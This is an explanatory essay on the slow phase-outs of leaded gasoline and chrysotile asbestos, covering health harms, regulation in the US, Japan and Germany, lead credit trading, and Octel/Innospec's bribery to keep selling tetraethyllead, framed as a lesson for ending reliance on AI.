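# The slow global phase-outs of leaded gasoline and chrysotile asbestos, and what they imply for ending reliance on AI

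## Leaded gasoline, chrysotile asbestos, and what it means to end their use

Leaded gasoline is motor fuel that contains a lead additive, usually tetraethyllead (TEL), to stop engines from knocking. Refiners added TEL to most of the world's gasoline for much of the twentieth century. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a fibrous mineral that manufacturers mix into cement and brake linings. Both products kill people, and governments have been restricting both since the 1970s. The last ordinary service stations to sell leaded gasoline, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021, but factories around the world still used about 930,000 metric tons of asbestos in 2025, practically all of it chrysotile.

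Most rich countries gave up leaded gasoline and chrysotile asbestos well before the rest of the world did, and a few governments and companies strongly influenced how long the others took. Anyone who wanted every country to stop relying on artificial intelligence (AI) would also run into the last users and the firms that sell to them, even though AI has little in common with a fuel additive or a roofing fibre.

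### Knock, octane and the choice of lead

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, then lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more work out of the same fuel, but past a certain point some of the mixture ignites by itself at the wrong moment, which engineers call knock. Drivers hear it as a metallic pinging. Sutton notes in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel* that knock wastes power and damages the engine. A fuel's octane number measures how much compression it can take before it knocks. A fuel rated 90 knocks like a test blend of 90 percent iso-octane, which resists knock well, and 10 percent heptane, which barely resists it at all.

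Charles Kettering, who became head of research at General Motors, and his assistant Thomas Midgley began looking for a cure for engine knock in 1916. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) reconstructs the search from Midgley's office files, which reached a public archive only in 1991. The two men could either replace between a tenth and a half of the gasoline with a liquid that resists knock, such as alcohol or benzene, or find a substance that worked at a few grams per gallon. Iodine worked but was expensive and corrosive. Aniline also worked. Midgley tried it in January 1919, when he had two weeks to persuade his new employers that fuel research was worth funding and was testing whatever was on the laboratory shelf. On 9 December 1921 he tried tetraethyl lead (TEL). According to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, two or three grams per gallon, about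 one part in a thousand, eliminated the knock in the test engine.

TEL appealed to refiners because they needed well under a teaspoonful per gallon, whereas using alcohol meant buying, shipping and blending a second liquid for at least a tenth of every gallon sold. Kettering seems to have seen TEL as a temporary measure that would allow high-compression engines, which could later run on alcohol when the oil ran out, as geologists then expected. He lost that argument inside the company, and oil proved plentiful and TEL profitable.

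TEL was the cheap remedy, but people knew at the time that there were others. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923–24. In October 1924 five men died after working with concentrated TEL at a New Jersey refinery, and Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale warned that spreading lead through the general fuel supply would be a catastrophic mistake. General Motors and its partners answered that no other additive would do. Kovarik reads the files as showing that Kettering and others at the company did not believe this. He admits that the record has large gaps, including missing laboratory notebooks, but the tests and patents on alcohol and benzene blends are hard to explain otherwise. The warnings changed little. By the 1970s almost all gasoline contained lead, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) press release announcing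 the end of its campaign against the fuel.

### What chrysotile does in cement and brakes

Asbestos is a trade name for six silicate minerals that split into fine, flexible fibres. *Elimination of asbestos-related diseases*, a World Health Organization policy paper, attributes their usefulness to high tensile strength, poor heat conduction and resistance to chemicals. Chrysotile, the only one of the six with significant commercial use in this century, belongs to the serpentine group, while the other five are amphiboles.

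Cement bears weight well but cracks when bent or pulled. Chrysotile fibres mixed into it hold it together, so factories can make thin roofing sheet and water pipe that would otherwise break. In brake pads and clutches, the fibre's resistance to heat matters more. A third use is small but has been hard to end. Some chlorine plants use asbestos diaphragms to separate the chlorine made at one end of an electrolytic cell from the sodium hydroxide made at the other.

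Construction dominates the remaining asbestos market. In the US Geological Survey's yearly summary, *Asbestos* (2026), Flanagan expects demand to continue for the foreseeable future, mainly for cement pipe and roofing in Asia. He estimates that Russia mined 310,000 tons in 2025, China and Kazakhstan 250,000 each, and Brazil 150,000. Nearly all uses of asbestos have substitutes, including cellulose, glass and polypropylene fibres. Some replacement fibres carry a high cancer hazard, according to WHO's *Asbestos* (2024), but builders can also use many low-hazard materials that contain no fibre.

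### The harm, and who bears it

Lead harms young children most, and they may absorb four to five times as much of a swallowed dose as adults do. WHO's *Lead poisoning* (2026) lists reduced IQ, shorter attention spans and poorer results at school among the lasting effects. WHO knows of no safe level, and even 3.5 micrograms per decilitre of blood may be associated with lower intelligence.

In adults, the main danger from lead is heart disease. WHO's current estimate is more than 3.5 million deaths in 2023, while its earlier *Exposure to lead* gave 1.5 million for 2021. Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally* explains that researchers had underestimated lead's effect on the heart, so the higher figure reflects a revised estimate rather than a doubling of deaths in two years. Both figures cover lead from every source, including paint, batteries and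 cookware, and by 2023 no country was selling leaded gasoline for ordinary cars. For leaded gasoline alone, the usual figure is UNEP's estimate that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. That estimate predates the revised view of lead's effect on the heart, and may well be too low if that view is right.

Asbestos kills mostly through the lungs. WHO holds that every form, including chrysotile, causes cancer of the lung, larynx and ovary, as well as mesothelioma, a cancer of the linings of the chest and abdomen. Asbestos also causes asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. WHO and the International Labour Organization attribute more than 200,000 deaths a year to exposure at work, over 70 percent of all deaths from work-related cancers. The *Chrysotile Asbestos Factsheet* (2025), from Australia's asbestos agency, gives a figure of 219,000. Producers dispute the inclusion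 of chrysotile among the harmful forms and argue that "controlled use" is safe enough, with employers limiting dust and cement binding the fibre.

Asbestos diseases take decades to appear. The Brussels Times' *Breathing in cancer* describes a Flemish man, Wim, who sorted asbestos-contaminated factory waste by hand in the late 1970s, handled asbestos again in a later job, and became breathless only decades afterwards. The WHO count uses estimates for 2016, so it mostly reflects fibre that people inhaled last century. A government that bans chrysotile pays for the change immediately but will see most of the benefit only after several elections.

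Most of the harm from both products falls inside the country that uses them. Cars that burn leaded gasoline release lead into the air and soil along their routes, and the children who live there take it in. Chrysotile endangers the people who saw the sheets, fit the pipes, repair the roofs and eventually demolish the buildings. The seller's country bears a smaller part of the harm. Miners and mill workers breathe asbestos fibre, and TEL, the lead additive in gasoline, poisoned the people who made it. Some harm also crosses borders in finished goods such as gaskets and brake parts, though Flanagan cannot say how much asbestos enters the United States that way.

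Countries could phase out either product at their own pace. A government could protect most of its own people without waiting for others to act. A country could also stop using the product at home while still selling it abroad, leaving most of the damage in the countries that bought it.

### Six events that people call "the end"

Newspapers, ministries and campaigners all announce that a country has "ended" leaded gasoline or asbestos, and they can mean quite different events:

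- a content limit, which caps how much lead or fibre a product may contain
- a safer grade on sale, which gives buyers an alternative and leaves the old product next to it
- a ban on sale
- a ban on mining or manufacture
- a ban on export, without which a country may go on supplying others
- the sale of the last stock, which can come before a ban or long after it

In the United States, the stages of ending leaded gasoline have been spread over decades. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first limits in November 1973, requiring refiners to reduce the average lead content of all their gasoline to 1.7 grams per gallon by July 1975 and 0.6 grams by July 1978 (EPA, 1973). Over the same years, it required stations to carry an unleaded grade for new cars with catalytic converters, the exhaust-cleaning devices that lead ruins. The EPA then cut the limit from 1.10 grams per gallon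 to 0.10 from the start of 1986 (EPA, 1985). The 1.10 limit was higher than the earlier 0.6 because it applied to each gallon of leaded fuel, whereas the 0.6 was an average that included unleaded fuel. A ban on sale for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996 (Federal Register, 1996). The start of the end could therefore be dated to 1975, the near-end to 1986, and the legal end for road vehicles to 1996. The phase-out is still incomplete because many small piston-engine aircraft burn leaded fuel.

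Official histories sometimes confuse limiting leaded gasoline with banning it. UNEP writes that most high-income countries had prohibited leaded gasoline by the 1980s. The United States was one of the first to act, but in the 1980s it had only a strict limit on lead content.

American chrysotile has an even wider spread of dates. The last US asbestos mine closed in 2002, and imports of raw fibre became illegal in May 2024. Most chlorine plants may use their stocks until 2029, and the rest until 2036. One imported product, a sheet gasket for the disposal of nuclear material, stays legal until the end of 2037. Flanagan warned that lawsuits could still shift the later dates. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, has since dismissed every challenge to the rule, without deciding whether it was lawful, because no challenger from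 industry or public health had shown standing to sue. The rule does not cover asbestos already in American buildings, and EPA does not plan to propose one that does until June 2027, according to National Law Review's *EPA Seeks Information to Develop TSCA Regulation for Legacy Uses* (2026).

The United States had almost stopped using asbestos well before any of these bans. Its consumption peaked at 803,000 tons in 1973 and had fallen to 500 tons or less by 2018, when importing the fibre was still legal. Flanagan attributes the decline to health and liability worries, which pushed buyers towards other materials.

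A country can be at several stages of a phase-out at once. CNA's *'Not rocket science'* (2026) reports that Malaysia has kept chrysotile out of all government buildings since 2005 but still lets private builders import it. Brazil's highest court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, but the country's only producer reported export sales of 166,890 tons in 2024.

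### Both substances since the 1970s

| Year | Leaded gasoline | Chrysotile | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | First US limits on lead content, to apply from 1975 | US asbestos use peaks at 803,000 tons | EPA; Flanagan |
| 1986 | US limit drops to 0.10 grams per gallon | | EPA |
| 1989 | | EPA bans almost all asbestos products | National Law Review |
| 1991 | | A US appeals court overturns that ban | National Law Review |
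| 1996 | US ban on sale for road vehicles | | Federal Register |
| 2002 | UNEP and partners start a global campaign; 117 countries still use the fuel | Last US mine closes | UNEP; Flanagan |
| 2006 | Sub-Saharan Africa completes its switch | A few governments begin to block chrysotile's listing under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals | UNEP, for gasoline |
| 2017 | | Brazil's highest court rules against mining, sale and use | Flanagan |
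| 2021 | Algeria sells the last stock | | UNEP |
| 2024 | | US bans imports of raw fibre | Flanagan |
| 2025 | | World use is about 930,000 tons, down from some 2 million in 2000 | Flanagan |
| 2026 | | A US appeals court dismisses the challenges to the 2024 rule | Engelhardt |

The phase-out of leaded gasoline took 46 years, from the first American limit to the last sales in Algeria, and 25 of those years came after the United States had banned it outright. Chrysotile is still in use. If world use kept falling at its average rate since 2000, it would reach zero in the late 2040s, but Flanagan's forecast of steady Asian demand gives little reason to expect that.

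Ignorance explains little of the delay. Scientists had warned about lead in fuel since the 1920s, and more than 50 countries have now banned asbestos. Substitutes were available for both. The remaining questions are why some governments kept buying after others had stopped, what the companies that made tetraethyl lead (TEL) and mined chrysotile did to keep them buying, and how many years each of these factors added to the delay.

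## The first restrictions on leaded gasoline: the United States, Japan and Europe

Several American cities and states banned leaded gasoline within a few years of its launch, but those bans lapsed. According to *The History of the Elimination of Leaded Gasoline* (Umeda, 2022), New York City kept its ban for more than three years in the 1920s, and producers stopped making the fuel for over nine months in 1925. Japan, West Germany and the United States acted nationally around 1970, within about four years of one another, and which came first depends on which measures are counted.

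### Who acted first

Japan was the first to restrict leaded gasoline. In April 1970 the press reported that people living near the Ushigome Yanagicho crossing, a busy junction in a low-lying part of Tokyo, had unusually high levels of lead in their blood. Later tests cast doubt on the figures, but by then the public wanted lead removed from gasoline. In June the trade ministry called for gradual cuts, and in March 1971 the cabinet lowered the legal maximum from 1.3 to 0.3 cubic centimetres of TEL per litre.

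The scare strengthened the policy, but work on it had started earlier. Umeda found that in February 1970 the ministry and the carmakers were already moving towards technology that needed unleaded fuel, because they expected the United States to tighten its exhaust limits and wanted Japanese cars to meet them.

Japan then missed its own deadline by twelve years. Uchida (1971), in *ガソリンの無鉛化についての問題点* ("Problems in making gasoline lead-free"), describes a plan to remove lead from both regular and premium gasoline from 1 April 1974. Saito (1975), in *Some Problems from Lead-free Gasoline*, reports that refiners began distributing unleaded regular only in February 1975 and kept a leaded premium grade to protect the valves of older cars. Cosmo Oil, a Japanese refiner, dates the first sales of unleaded premium to 1983. By 1986 all Japanese gasoline for road vehicles was free of lead, and Our World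 in Data counts Japan as the first country to ban leaded gasoline completely.

West Germany passed its gasoline lead act on 5 August 1971. The government gave its reasons in the bill it sent to parliament that March, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verminderung von Luftverunreinigungen durch Ottokraftstoffe für Kraftfahrzeugmotore* (Bundestag, 1971). Refiners had been adding more lead, raising the average from 0.36 grams per litre in 1967 to 0.44 in mid-1970, with no gain in octane. The bill set a maximum of 0.40 grams from January 1972, which refineries could meet with existing equipment, and 0.15 grams from January 1976. To replace enough lead to meet the second limit, they would have to build units that rearrange gasoline molecules into higher-octane forms, which no German refinery yet had. The government expected the price to rise by up to two pfennigs a litre and thought cleaner air was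 worth it. The bill also barred other metal additives without government approval, because the government feared that refiners would turn to manganese compounds.

West Berlin needed special treatment because it bought 60 percent of its gasoline from East Germany, where the lead content was higher. Refiners could also apply for waivers. A later amending bill in the Bundestag allowed waivers from the 0.15 limit until the end of 1977, but charged the holder one or two pfennigs per litre. This was about what the government had expected compliance to cost, so refiners gained little by delaying.

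The United States was the last of the three to announce limits on lead content, in November 1973. A series of adjustments then pushed the first deadline from 1975 back to October 1979 (Newell and Rogers, 2003, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*). Until July 1985, American leaded gasoline could legally contain more lead than the German maximum of 0.15 grams per litre (about 0.57 grams per US gallon).

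But the United States was ahead on unleaded fuel, which turned out to matter more than the early limits. Time's *The No-Lead Era* (1974) reported that by June 1974 drivers were seeing a third sign at the pump, "unleaded", next to regular and premium.

### The catalytic converter

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust system with a thin layer of metal, such as platinum, on its inner surfaces. Carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react there to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead in the exhaust coats the metal and stops the reaction, which engineers call poisoning the catalyst.

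In 1970 Congress ordered a 90 percent cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by the 1975 model year, and the same cut in nitrogen oxides by the 1976 model year. The car industry was relying on catalytic converters to meet these limits, so in January 1973 the EPA required every station that sold at least 200,000 gallons a year to offer an unleaded grade by July 1974. New cars with converters had to have a narrow filler inlet that would take only the nozzle of an unleaded pump.

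Oil companies sued, and in *Amoco Oil Company et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld almost the whole rule. Judge J. Skelly Wright observed that refining gasoline without lead was neither difficult nor very expensive. The companies objected mainly to the cost of cleaning or replacing tanks and pipes where decades of leaded fuel had left deposits.

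The EPA had meanwhile postponed the full exhaust standards by a year. Its interim standards made converters necessary only in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. The agency kept the unleaded rule for the whole country because Californians drive to other states. Ford then told a Senate subcommittee that about 15 percent of its cars for the other 49 states would probably have converters, and General Motors thought most of its cars, perhaps all, might need them. General Motors had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation, the main TEL producer, in 1962 and no longer earned anything from the additive.

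From then on, nearly every new car needed unleaded fuel, so leaded gasoline would have slowly dwindled as old cars were scrapped, even without limits on its lead content. The majority in *Ethyl Corp v Environmental Protection Agency* noted in 1976 that about 90 percent of American gasoline still contained lead. Newell and Rogers report an estimate that the limits on refiners caused about 36 percent of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. The replacement of old cars accounted for the rest. By 1981 the two together had cut gasoline lead to a level that replacement alone would not have reached until about 1987.

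Japan took its catalytic converter policy largely from the United States. Its exhaust limits for 1975 and 1976 followed those of the US Clean Air Act, according to Zwischengas, a German-language motoring archive. West Germany had limited lead without requiring converters, so its drivers had less need for unleaded fuel.

### How much proof the law required

The EPA limited lead in ordinary gasoline under a separate power to regulate any additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency reasoned that high concentrations of lead are toxic, that people absorb lead from the air, and that gasoline engines emitted about 90 percent of airborne lead. It did not claim that gasoline was the only source.

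Oil industry representatives also testified during the fuel shortages of the 1970s that the limits would make gasoline unaffordable and leave the industry without money to look for oil, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), an advocacy group. The EPA estimated that the limits would cost at most $75 million, or less than a tenth of a cent per gallon, and would increase the country's crude oil use in 1980 by 0.4 percent.

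Ethyl, DuPont, two other chemical companies and the refiners' association challenged the limits in court. In January 1975 a three-judge panel struck them down by two to one. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), the panel required the EPA to prove that car exhaust adds a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this added lead causes a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

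That test was very hard to meet because a child takes in lead from paint, food, water and air, and it all mixes in the blood. Each supplier can blame the others, and a regulator who must first isolate the harm done by one source will rarely be able to act against any of them.

The full D.C. Circuit voted 6–3 to rehear the case, and in March 1976 it reversed the panel. The majority in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) read "will endanger" as allowing the EPA to act on a significant risk before anyone could prove that harm had happened. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that June. The industry lost the case but gained some time, because the EPA had suspended enforcement of the limits in February 1975 and did not lift the suspension until 1976.

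### The blood-lead survey of 1976–1980

The evidence the panel had asked for arrived a few years later, partly because a large government health survey, NHANES II, happened to be measuring lead in Americans' blood just as refiners were using less of it. The survey covered 27,801 people between February 1976 and February 1980 and measured blood lead in 9,933 of them, according to LEAD Action News, an Australian campaign group's newsletter. In a preliminary analysis, CDC, the US public health agency, found that the average had fallen from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre, or 36.7 percent. The final analysis gave a slightly smaller drop of 5.4 micrograms, still about 37 percent.

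A travelling survey can easily produce a false trend if, say, it reaches cities before villages or the laboratory's instruments drift. The analysts therefore adjusted for age, sex, race, income, region, season and type of residence, and the fall remained. Laboratory staff also measured control samples without knowing which ones they were, and the readings did not drift over the four years. Changes in paint or diet seemed unlikely to explain a fall on this scale. Blood lead closely followed the amount of lead in gasoline, both overall and in almost every subgroup.

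Lead in gasoline and lead in blood could fall together without one causing the other, and the industry maintained that cars were not a major source of lead in blood. An experiment around Turin, Italy, tested the link more directly by tracing lead through its isotopes, whose proportions differ from mine to mine. For a time the region's gasoline contained lead from Broken Hill in Australia. After 1979 the Broken Hill signature in residents' blood dropped by 30 percent, which suggested that gasoline had supplied about that share of the lead in their bodies.

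Blood lead fell more in the United States than in Turin, although American refiners were still using plenty of lead in 1980. Either Americans took in more of their lead from gasoline than people in Turin did, or other sources were shrinking at the same time. The exact share from gasoline is uncertain, but it is hard to believe that it was trivial. Pirkle, Brody and colleagues (1994) compared the first survey with another that ran to 1991 and found that blood lead had kept falling as gasoline lead disappeared.

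### How deregulation produced a stricter limit

In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced that it would review the lead limits. Loeb recalls in *Leading the Charge* that everyone expected the review to weaken them. The additive makers argued that the limits were unnecessary because lead was already disappearing as old cars were retired. Small refiners said they could not comply in time.

Most large refiners supported repeal at first. But several had already paid for equipment that could make high-octane gasoline with less lead, and they came to see that repeal would help competitors who had not. They preferred to keep the limits and end the special treatment of small refineries. Then the CDC published its findings on lead and health in 1982, and health officials, environmental groups and the EPA's own staff opposed any weakening of the limits. The EPA tightened the rules that October.

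The old limit applied to a refinery's average across all its gasoline, including unleaded, so a refinery that made half its gasoline without lead could put a full gram in each leaded gallon and still average 0.5 grams. As unleaded sales grew, refineries could put more lead in each leaded gallon. The 1982 rules stopped this by setting a new limit of 1.10 grams per leaded gallon. By mid-1983, they had also ended the allowances that let the smallest refineries average up to 2.65 grams.

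Small refiners went to court again in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force*, a D.C. Circuit case. One of the three judges was Malcolm Wilkey, who had written the panel opinion against the EPA in 1975. This time the court had population data, and its opinion included a section on the correlation between gasoline lead and blood lead, according to the contents list in Environmental Law Reporter (1983). The refiners won only a slight extension of some deadlines.

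### Trading lead by the gram

The 1982 rules also let refineries trade. Suppose that the limit is 1.10 grams per leaded gallon and that refinery A, which has modern equipment, makes 10 million gallons at 0.90. It has used 0.20 grams per gallon less than it could have:

10,000,000 × (1.10 − 0.90) = 2,000,000 grams of credit

Refinery B lacks the equipment and makes 10 million gallons at 1.30 grams of lead per gallon. It exceeds the limit by 10,000,000 × (1.30 − 1.10) = 2,000,000 grams, the same amount as A's credits. If B buys those credits, both refineries comply. Together they have put 22 million grams into 20 million gallons, an average of 1.10 grams per gallon, so the total is the same as if each had met the limit separately.

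Newell and Rogers give a typical early price of less than one cent per gram. At that price, B would pay A under $20,000, or less than a fifth of a cent per gallon, and could put off building a new unit. The share of all lead that was traded rose from about 7 percent in the third quarter of 1983 to more than 50 percent in the second quarter of 1987. On balance, small refiners gained time by buying credits from large refiners that had already learned to do without the lead.

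Trading let refineries transfer lead credits to one another within the same quarter. Banking, which the EPA added in 1985, let a refinery save credits for a later year. The limit was due to fall to 0.50 grams of lead per gallon in July 1985 and to 0.10 in January 1986. A refinery that made 10 million gallons at 0.30 grams per gallon in late 1985 could bank 2 million grams of credit, enough to make another 10 million gallons at 0.30 in 1986. Refiners could use or sell banked credits until the end of 1987.

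Refiners banked 10.6 billion grams of lead, more than the EPA's highest forecast of 9.1 billion, and the price of a credit rose to between two and five cents. The agency had expected banking to save refiners up to $226 million. Banking led to cuts in 1985 but allowed leaded gasoline to exceed the new limit through 1986 and 1987. Refineries did not all have to meet the 0.10 standard until January 1988. Newell and Rogers judge that banking sped up the overall decline because refiners started cutting lead at once. Their savings figures are rougher because the EPA never collected full price data.

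The credits also attracted people the EPA had not expected. A large service station could mix nine gallons of leaded gasoline at 1.10 grams with one gallon of alcohol, bring the average down to 0.99, and sell the difference as credits. Alcohol was the same remedy for knock that General Motors had passed over in the 1920s. By early 1986, some 600 of these blenders had registered trades, against about 250 ordinary refineries. The blenders' reports were full of errors, and some traders, mostly small ones, claimed credits for gasoline they had never made. After the EPA began auditing suspects, it proposed more than $54 million in penalties in 1987 alone.

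### The 1985 cost-benefit study

In 1985 the EPA expected refiners to use 35.7 billion grams of lead in 1988, up from its earlier forecast of 21.4 billion. This contradicted the additive makers' 1982 claim that lead would soon disappear by itself. One reason for the increase was that 16 percent of the vehicles that needed unleaded fuel were running on leaded. Leaded cost about seven cents a gallon less, and some drivers found ways around the narrow filler inlet to save money, which put lead into the air and ruined their catalytic converters. Time's *Putting the Knock on Lead* reported that leaded fuel still made up about 45 percent of sales.

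Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, the EPA's study of the change, compared a limit of 0.10 grams with the existing 1.10, year by year. They set the extra cost of refining against four kinds of benefit. For 1986, Newell and Rogers give these figures from the study, in millions of 1983 dollars:

| Item | 1986 |
|---|---|
| Medical care and remedial teaching that children would no longer need | 600 |
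| Less pollution from cars with ruined converters | 222 |
| Lower maintenance costs and better fuel economy | 1,101 |
| Less high blood pressure, and fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths, among men aged 40–59 | 5,897 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Extra cost of refining | 608 |
| Net benefit | 7,213 |

The benefits were almost thirteen times the cost. Three-quarters of them depended on the link between lead and blood pressure, which was then new and open to dispute, so the study also gave totals without it. The remaining benefits were still about three times the cost. Savings on fuel and maintenance alone exceeded the cost, so even someone who doubted all the medical evidence had reason to support the change.

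The study's estimate for children covered only the roughly 171,000 who would no longer have more than 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1986. It counted savings of about $900 in medical care and $2,600 in extra schooling for each child. It put no money value on intelligence lost at lower lead levels. The average American had 10 micrograms in 1980, well above the level that WHO now associates with possible harm, so the study left out most of the children whom lead affected.

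The original proposal was to reach 0.10 grams by 1988. The agency concluded from the analysis that refiners could meet that limit by January 1986, because large refiners already had the technology. By then most refiners accepted the case for removing lead, and only the additive makers and small refineries still opposed the rule.

### From a trace of lead to a ban

The EPA had also estimated that a complete ban in 1988 would cost refiners a further $149 million and bring benefits of between $193 million and $635 million. It still waited, because it was worried about older engines. Lead leaves a deposit that cushions the exhaust valves where they close, and without it the valves of some older engines can wear into their seats. *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that the EPA relied on three vehicle studies. These suggested that such engines needed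 between 0.04 and 0.07 grams of lead per gallon, so the limit of 0.10 left a margin. The EPA even refused to give refiners credit for going lower.

The worry was probably exaggerated for ordinary cars. *The elimination of lead in gasoline*, a Princeton chapter, concludes that all cars, even those without hardened valve seats, can run on unleaded fuel alone. In the late 1980s a member of the Bundestag asked the West German government whether it knew of any engine demonstrably damaged by low-lead or unleaded fuel of the right octane. The government replied that in practice nobody could trace extra wear beyond doubt to a lack of lead.

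Waiting did little harm in the United States because refiners were already using little lead. By 1988 they were using less than one percent of the amount they had used in 1970, according to the EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (1996). Congress passed the ban on road use in 1990, and it took effect in 1996. By then, only one of the refiners that had made leaded gasoline in 1995 was still making it, for off-road uses. The ban did not cover aircraft, racing cars, farm machinery or boats.

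Europe took longer. West Germany had limited lead early, but it still allowed 0.15 grams per litre when Helmut Kohl's government drafted the Bundestag bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Benzinbleigesetzes*, an amendment with changes due in January 1988. Germany ended leaded gasoline only in 1996, after Austria, Denmark and Sweden. The European Community first required its members to sell unleaded fuel alongside leaded. The European Union then banned leaded gasoline in 2000, with temporary exemptions for some countries and a small allowance for old cars. By then the remaining makers of TEL were selling mostly to poorer countries, where many cars lacked the catalytic converters that lead ruins.

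## Octel and Innospec: selling tetraethyllead as its markets closed

By the late 1990s most of the world's TEL came from one company, Associated Octel, which made it at Ellesmere Port in north-west England. Octel changed its name to Innospec in 2006. In 2010 it pleaded guilty in Washington and London to crimes that included bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to buy TEL. Court papers and company filings describe the business in detail, including the price per ton and the wording of false invoices.

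### How two producers became one

Until 1994 the two largest makers of tetraethyllead (TEL) were Octel and Ethyl, the company that had fought the EPA's lead limits in court. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Orders to Aid Public Comment* (1998), the two companies made a series of agreements between October 1993 and March 1994 under which Ethyl would stop making TEL and resell Octel's instead. Ethyl then closed its only TEL factory, in Sarnia, Canada.

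The agreements limited Ethyl to a fixed share of Octel's production capacity, and Octel could cut that capacity whenever it liked. In the United States and some other countries, the price Ethyl paid also rose whenever Octel raised its own prices. Octel could therefore charge more with less risk of losing customers to Ethyl, because Ethyl had no extra TEL to sell them and its own costs would rise too.

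The commission, which enforces American competition law, charged both companies with restraining trade. They settled in June 1998. Octel agreed to sell Ethyl as much TEL as it wanted for American customers, at a price no longer tied to Octel's own. But few Americans still bought TEL, and the cap still applied in the rest of the world. That October the two companies began selling TEL together, under Octel's name, almost everywhere outside North America and the European Union.

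In March 2010 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations* called Innospec the world's only manufacturer of TEL, which was probably a slight exaggeration. *Serious Fraud Office v Papachristos & Anor* (2014), an English Court of Appeal judgment on two of the company's former managers, says only that it was the one major manufacturer by 2001. *The Pertamina Bribery Case* (Movanet, 2010) quotes British prosecutors as finding that Innospec's agents in Indonesia wanted money to bribe a rival agent who was offering TEL from China. It is unclear how much TEL China could have supplied.

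### A plan for a shrinking market

Octel's American parent, Great Lakes Chemical, spun it off in May 1998. Octel Corp.'s *Form 10-K Annual Report* (1999), its first as an independent company, reported that TEL made up 79 percent of sales and that Octel met about 80 percent of world demand. TEL sales volume had fallen by about 12 percent a year since 1990, and managers expected it to fall by about 15 percent a year from then on, which would halve it in a little over four years. Octel planned to "maximize the cash flow through the decline".

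Octel did this partly by cutting costs. It closed its French and Italian plants in 1996 and one of its three British TEL plants in December 1998, and it expected its British workforce to fall from 1,800 in 1996 to half that by mid-1999. It sold to some 200 refineries, many on long-term contracts. Refineries owned by British Petroleum, Mobil and Texaco, former partners in the business, received a share of the profits based on how much they kept buying.

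Octel evidently had room to raise prices, although the filing describes the TEL market as highly competitive because refiners could also raise octane with ethanol or better equipment. In the first nine months of one year after the spin-off, Innospec reported TEL sales of $192.4 million, up 1.9 percent, while volumes fell 14.6 percent. The average price must therefore have risen by about 19 percent (1.019 ÷ 0.854 = 1.19). In the third quarter, gross profit was 53 percent of TEL sales.

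The high price of TEL gave refiners only a weak incentive to switch to the alternatives. In early 2005 Indonesia paid about $10,700 a ton, or roughly one cent a gram. At that price, the two or three grams per gallon that stopped the knock in the 1921 engine test would have cost a refiner two or three cents. A 19 percent price rise would have added about half a cent a gallon, hardly enough to justify rebuilding a refinery.

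### Payments in Indonesia

From about 2000, Octel's main customers for TEL were Iran, South Africa, Venezuela and Indonesia. In Indonesia it sold mostly to Pertamina, the state oil company, through a local agent, PT Soegih Interjaya. The agent earned a commission on each sale and passed some of it to officials.

The SEC (2010), which regulates American stock markets, described the payments in a civil complaint against Innospec. One went to an Indonesian official who worked at the energy ministry and later at the state oil and gas authority. For 2000 and 2001, Octel agreed to pay him $40 a ton on orders above 4,000 tons and $50 a ton on orders above 5,000, so he earned more when Indonesia bought more lead. He was due $261,055 for the first year and $294,970 for the second. At $50 a ton, the difference implies that Indonesia bought about 680 tons more in 2001 than in 2000, although the world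 market was shrinking. Octel recorded one of the payments as "legal fees".

Octel also sent $700,000 to a Swiss bank account in 2000 and 2001 in return for all of Pertamina's TEL orders until 2003. According to the SEC's *David P. Turner and Ousama M. Naaman*, Octel gave the agent money to buy a Mercedes for a Pertamina official.

By 2004 Indonesia was planning to switch to unleaded gasoline in January 2005. In May 2004 an employee of the agent emailed Octel that his boss was working hard to stop the switch and might need extra money for "Lead Defense activities". That January Pertamina ordered another 446.4 tons. Octel paid the agent $300,000 to pass on to the official who approved the order, and in April it paid for him and his family to visit Britain.

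British prosecutors named Rachmat Sudibyo, a former director general of oil and gas, and Suroso Atmomartoyo, a Pertamina director, as recipients of bribes. The Jakarta Post (2010) reported that both men denied this and that Suroso said he had ordered TEL imports from Innospec to stop.

Estimates of Innospec's bribes in Indonesia differ. The SEC put them at $2.9 million, while The Independent's *British chemical firm Innospec fined for Indonesia bribes* reported more than $8.5 million. The Court of Appeal put commissions at $11.7 million on sales of just over $170 million, and said an unknown part of the commissions went on bribes.

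### Payments in Iraq

Iraq was under United Nations sanctions until 2003, but the UN's Oil for Food programme let it sell oil and spend the proceeds on approved supplies, including TEL. From 2000, Iraqi ministries demanded secret kickbacks of 10 percent from suppliers. Octel's Swiss subsidiary, Alcor, added 10 percent to the price it showed the UN and sent the extra to Iraq through its agent, Ousama Naaman. The money came from the account meant to pay for food and medicine. Alcor paid kickbacks on three contracts and promised them on two more, but the 2003 invasion came before the Iraqis could collect, and Alcor kept the extra 10 percent on those two as profit.

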